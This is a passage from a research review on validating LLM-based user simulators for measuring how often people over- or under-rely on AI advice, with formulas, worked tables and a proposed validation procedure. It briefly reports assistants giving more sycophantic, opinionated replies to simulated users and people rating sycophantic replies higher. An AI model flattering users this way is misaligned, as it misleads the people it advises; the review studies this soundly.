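Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objected that Centaur models behavior without cognition. An evaluator mainly needs the behavior, but the objection still matters because a model that has learned which choices people make, but not why, may fail when a new situation gives them different reasons. Choosing between gambles is very different from talking to an assistant that defends a false answer, and none of the transfer tests that Binz and colleagues describe involved advice from an AI. Jones and colleagues' experiments would be a demanding test, because a model would have to predict both how often people give up a correct answer and how much less often they do so after feedback.

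## How far can a wrong reliance rate mislead a team evaluation, and how should a simulator be checked?

No prompting or training method has yet been shown to make a simulator overrely on AI advice as often as people do, so anyone who uses a simulator has to allow for an error in its overreliance rate. When every question has two possible answers, a short formula gives the effect of that error on a team evaluation.

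### From reliance to team accuracy

With two options, someone who rejects wrong advice automatically picks the right answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, therefore treats appropriate reliance and decision accuracy as the same quantity. The team gets a question right if the advice is correct and the person follows it, or if the advice is wrong and the person rejects it:

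team accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Here p is the assistant's accuracy, c is the share of correct advice the person follows (100% minus the underreliance rate), and o is the overreliance rate.

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions. People follow 95% of its correct advice, which gives them 76 right answers. If their overreliance rate is 60%, they also reject 8 of the 20 wrong answers, which brings their total to 84 right answers. The table repeats the calculation for two simulators that also follow 95% of correct advice.

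| User | Overreliance rate | Team accuracy | Change from the assistant alone | Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 84% | +4 points | 12 |
| Skeptical simulator | 20% | 92% | +12 points | 4 |
| Compliant simulator | 95% | 77% | −3 points | 19 |

The skeptical simulator makes the person's contribution look three times as large as it is, so a developer might count on users to catch errors that they will accept. The compliant simulator makes the gain look like a loss, so the developer might decide to remove the person from the process. In this example, the team does better than the assistant alone whenever the overreliance rate is below 80%.

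An error in the overreliance rate affects average accuracy less as assistants improve, because the formula multiplies that rate by the share of questions the assistant gets wrong. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, a 40-point error in the overreliance rate changes team accuracy by 2 points. But the skeptical simulator would accept only a third as many of the assistant's mistakes as people do, and in medicine or law that ratio may matter more than average accuracy.

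Underreliance becomes more important instead. People who reject 5% of this better assistant's correct advice lose almost 5 right answers per 100 questions, and they have only 5 wrong answers to catch. They would have to catch 95% of its errors to match the assistant alone. A simulator used with a very accurate assistant therefore needs an underreliance rate accurate to within a point or two.

On questions with more than two options, the second term must be multiplied by the share of rejections that lead to the right answer. A simulator that knows more than the people it represents would probably get this share wrong too.

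### Choosing the wrong assistant or the wrong warning

A simulator's error may not cancel out when a developer compares two assistants if people can spot one assistant's mistakes more easily than the other's. Suppose assistant A is right 85% of the time and always sounds certain, while assistant B is right 80% of the time but expresses doubt about many of its wrong answers. If people follow 80% of A's wrong answers, 40% of B's, and 95% of the correct answers from both, they will be right 83.8% of the time with A and 88% with B. A simulator that also follows 95% of the correct answers, but only 20% of the wrong ones from either assistant, scores 92.8% with A and 92% with B. The developer would therefore choose A, even though people do better with B.

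The numbers are invented, but the models in Wang and Hu's trivia game did respond to expressed confidence less than half as strongly as people did.

Raees and Papangelis found that some interventions, including cognitive forcing and prompts to deliberate, help people rely on AI more appropriately. A simulator whose overreliance rate is close to 0% or 100% could also hide such a benefit. If a warning shifts the score in a logistic model of reliance by a fixed amount, it changes the rate most when the rate is near 50% and very little near the extremes. In the next table, the warning shifts everyone's score by the same amount (0.8 on the logistic scale). It also reduces the share of good advice they follow from 95% to 93%. The assistant is right 80% of the time.

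| User | Overreliance, no warning | Overreliance, with warning | Team accuracy, no warning | Team accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| Compliant simulator | 95% | 90% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Very skeptical simulator | 5% | 2% | 95.0% | 94.0% |

The warning improves results by 2.4 points with people but appears to worsen them with both simulators, even though both respond to it in the right direction and with the same underlying sensitivity as people.

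### Assistants trained with an unrealistic user

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, so a simulator's flaws can affect the product itself. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares several copies of a small assistant (Qwen2.5-3B) whose training differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. One simulated user was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a person. Another was the same larger model after further training on what real people had written in WildChat. Two other language models scored each practice conversation, and the training made high-scoring behavior more likely.

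The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-based user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time.

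A test with the original role-playing simulator would have missed this failure. When that simulator was the test user, training with it raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost matching the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulator. When the WildChat-based simulator was the test user, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it is therefore a cheap way to find some of these problems before recruiting participants.

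More realistic prompting helped somewhat. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting practice conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding descriptions of the user, such as being impatient, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the WildChat-based user won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model to simulate the user improved results significantly only for the WildChat-based user.

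The study shows that an unrealistic simulated user can waste training, but not that training with one makes people overrely more on the assistant. Participants judged writing, where there is usually no wrong answer to accept. The assistants trained with the two kinds of simulated user also did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding in WildBench. People's preferences are a poor guide to whether an assistant misleads them. In *PRISM-X*, an experiment with 530 people, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated more sycophantic replies higher, even after allowing for length.

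Still, the effect on reliance could be serious if developers rewarded an assistant for the simulated user's final accuracy. This reward would do little to teach the assistant to express doubt if the simulator caught nearly every error by itself, and nothing if the simulator accepted all advice, because doubt would then never change the outcome.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

A simulator that gives realistic answers may not respond realistically to a change in the assistant. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment on climate attitudes involving 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received one of 11 messages or exercises, such as a statement of the scientific consensus, or nothing. Three inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini, used each participant's profile to predict their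 beliefs, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that paid for tree planting.

The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regression models. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

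Choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts for simulating people who had seen no message, as a developer without experimental data would have to. The prompt with the smallest error included real answers from six similar people. In the full experiment, this prompt increased the error in the estimated effects for 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, even though its examples came from people who had seen the same message. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of tree-planting effort, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

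The models were less accurate about what people did than about what they believed. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with tree-planting effort (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to behavior. Reliance is also a behavior, so a simulator could make the same mistake by assuming that users who doubt the advice will reject it, when real users sometimes follow it anyway.

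*HumanStudy-Bench* tested ten newer models on 12 classic psychology and economics experiments. Its score for effect sizes measures whether the simulated effects have the right overall scale and whether the effects that are large in people are also large in the simulation. A perfect match scores 1. The best simulator scored 0.265, while an ideal repeat of the human studies would score about 0.93. Many simulators did well on scale, but none had a correlation above 0.31 with the pattern of human effects. That weakness matters to a developer with five possible warnings, who needs to know which ones would have large effects in people.

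A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the simulated person changes between conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this "user drift". If a prompt specifies only a 30-year-old man, the model may infer that he is a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical terms, and that he is less active when another coach speaks generally. A difference in satisfaction with the two coaches could then arise because different kinds of men rated them. Random assignment prevents this in a real experiment because the coach a participant is assigned doesn't change how athletic he already is.

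The same thing could distort a test of overreliance. An assistant that gives technical explanations may lead the simulator to play a more expert user, who then resists wrong advice. The developer would credit the explanations with reducing overreliance, when the reduction came from simulating a more expert user.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about things the assistant can't have changed, such as race or citizenship, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They then measure how far the answers differ between conditions:

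drift = ½ × sum over possible answers of |share in condition A − share in condition B|

If 30% of simulated users say they have a science degree after talking to assistant A and 50% after talking to assistant B, the drift is 0.2. Chance produces some drift in small samples, so a sensible baseline is the drift between two runs of the same condition.

They found substantial drift in surveys and in conversations about books and films, though two older or smaller models drifted little in the film conversations. Adding more traits to the prompt and holding them fixed in both conditions often reduced the drift. General traits such as income and education sometimes made it worse at first, while traits closely related to the topic helped more. For reliance, the most useful traits to fix are probably the user's knowledge of the subject and experience with AI.

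### Where simulators do better

Some comparisons are more encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, 530 participants each talked to the same four assistants, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment as each participant's simulated twin. Longer, more specific and more sycophantic replies raised an assistant's chance of being ranked first by about as much for the twins as for the people. The assistants' average popularity also matched closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two versions of the test, but each correlation is based on only four points, one per assistant.

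The twins achieved this while behaving differently from people. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy toward the assistant, the twins averaged 3.4 and people 1.2. When the twins held their own conversations, they picked the person's favorite assistant only 32% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They also ranked the first assistant in the list highest 45% of the time and the last one highest 7% of the time. Randomizing the order kept this bias from favoring any one assistant. So a simulator that gets the level of a behavior wrong can still get some effects right, at least for preferences. It is unknown whether this also holds for accepting wrong advice.

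Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, also found that models often reproduced the direction of human effects. The most successful models did so in seven of nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. However, the spread of the models' answers was often unlike the spread among people. The models also had more trouble when they had to interpret what other participants did. In one experiment, participants could infer from a long queue that informed customers thought a product was good, and no model reproduced both of the human responses to queues. Judging an assistant's advice is arguably closer to interpreting other participants' actions than to ordering stock.

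Other uses don't depend on the simulator's answers being typical of people. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants to find flaws in a study before real people take part. In one example, a survey asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI was not sure, while one who knew a lot answered "often" because they would be better at spotting such content. The question mixed up exposure to AI-made content with the ability to detect it. A researcher can recognize this flaw whether or not real people would give those answers in the same proportions. Twelve researchers who tried the system on their own studies found it useful, even where they doubted that the simulated population was realistic.

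An unvalidated simulator is therefore acceptable for finding bugs, unclear instructions and ambiguous questions. It is also useful for stress tests, because a conversation in which the assistant gives dangerous advice reveals a problem even if few real users behave like the simulated one. But success with a simulator shows only that the assistant can handle that simulator, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

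Screening many designs before a human study is riskier. Li and Ji accept this use, and Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, similarly consider informal validation useful for exploratory work but insufficient for confirming an effect. But a developer who drops every warning that doesn't change the simulator's behavior could discard the one that works on people, as in the example above. It is safer to use the simulator to choose which designs to test first, and to abandon a design only after testing it on people. Results from an unvalidated simulator are not enough evidence to publish an overreliance rate, a team accuracy or the effect of a warning.

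### A validation procedure

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that a simulator that sounds natural may still approve faulty work. Validation therefore has to start by testing how the simulator responds to wrong advice. The evaluator chooses questions from the intended task and plants wrong answers on some of them, preferably mistakes that real assistants have made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. To cover errors of omission, some material should contain faults that the assistant doesn't mention. The evaluator should tell human participants the correct answers at the end.

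People and simulators then get the same questions with the same advice, word for word. The simulator should also follow the same procedure as people, including any first answer given before the advice and any limit on look-ups. Live conversations can come afterwards. They are a less controlled test because the assistant may behave differently with a simulator. In *PRISM-X*, the assistant's replies to simulated users were more sycophantic and opinionated than its replies to people.

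The evaluator reports overreliance and underreliance separately, along with how often each user abandoned a correct first answer. Comparing the rates question by question is also useful, because a simulator can match people's average rate while making different mistakes.

The next step is to recruit a second group of people in the same way, to show how much human results vary between samples. Wang and Hu had to estimate this variation for the trivia game, but Zhang and colleagues had repeat studies from different sites. A simulator that differs from the first group about as much as the second group does is as good as the data can show.

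To validate effects, the test needs at least two conditions that people respond to differently, such as confident and hesitant wording. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, say 10 percentage points, and checks whether the simulated effect is reliably within that margin of the human one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show that this check can be almost meaningless. A simulator that never responds to anything will pass whenever

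|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < margin

A simulator that does not respond to a warning at all passes if the warning lowers human overreliance by 3 points with a standard error of 3.4, because the left side is then 8.6 points. It fails if the warning lowers overreliance by 20 points with the same standard error, because the left side is then 25.6 points.

Shao and colleagues applied this rule to GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 comparisons, and an unresponsive simulator would have matched 42 of those. The other 16 were good evidence that GPT-4's predictions tracked the treatments, since chance would have produced fewer than two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did less well in two experiments that told people how many others shared their concern about climate change. It matched three of the four human effects on people's intentions,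 but an unresponsive simulator would have matched all four. The human change in beliefs about what other people think was more than five times as large as Sonnet's.

The number of participants needed depends on the margin. With an overreliance rate of around 60% and a 10-point margin, giving a perfect simulator about an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 410 human decisions about wrong advice in each condition. If each participant sees eight wrong answers, that would be about 50 people, but one person's decisions tend to be similar, and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them raises the number to about 125. Two conditions and a repeat sample bring the total to around 500 people, somewhat fewer than ChatBench's main study needed. A 5-point margin would require four times as many. Validating a simulator therefore saves money only if the developer then uses it many times.

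The evaluator should reserve some tasks and at least one assistant for the final test, and keep them out of all prompt-writing and training. The tasks should include one where the simulator can recognize false claims from its own knowledge and one where it can't, because simulators seem to err in opposite directions in the two cases. The reserved assistant should be newer than the others, since developers will mostly use the simulator to test assistants that don't exist yet. The evaluator should also reserve some conditions, because Li and Ji found that the prompt with the most accurate level can have the least accurate effects.

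A simulator that fails may still reduce the number of people needed. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses some human data to correct the simulated results. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = simulator's rate on all questions + (human rate − simulator's rate) on the questions both answered

Suppose a simulator accepts 30% of wrong answers on 2,000 questions. On a random 200 of them, it accepts 33% and people accept 58%. Adding this 25-point gap to the 30% gives a corrected rate of 55%. The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it saves much human data only if the simulator tends to accept wrong answers on the same questions as people do. Even with the best weighting, the share of human data saved is at most the square of the correlation between the simulator's and people's acceptance rates across questions. A correlation of 0.3 would save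 at most 9% of the human data, and a correlation of 0.9 would save at most 81%.

Validation applies only to the model and prompt that the evaluator tested. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models, since the choice of model affects the assistant's measured success. If the simulators disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may share the same errors. When a provider replaces the underlying model, the evaluator has to repeat the test but can reuse the human answers if the questions and advice stay the same.
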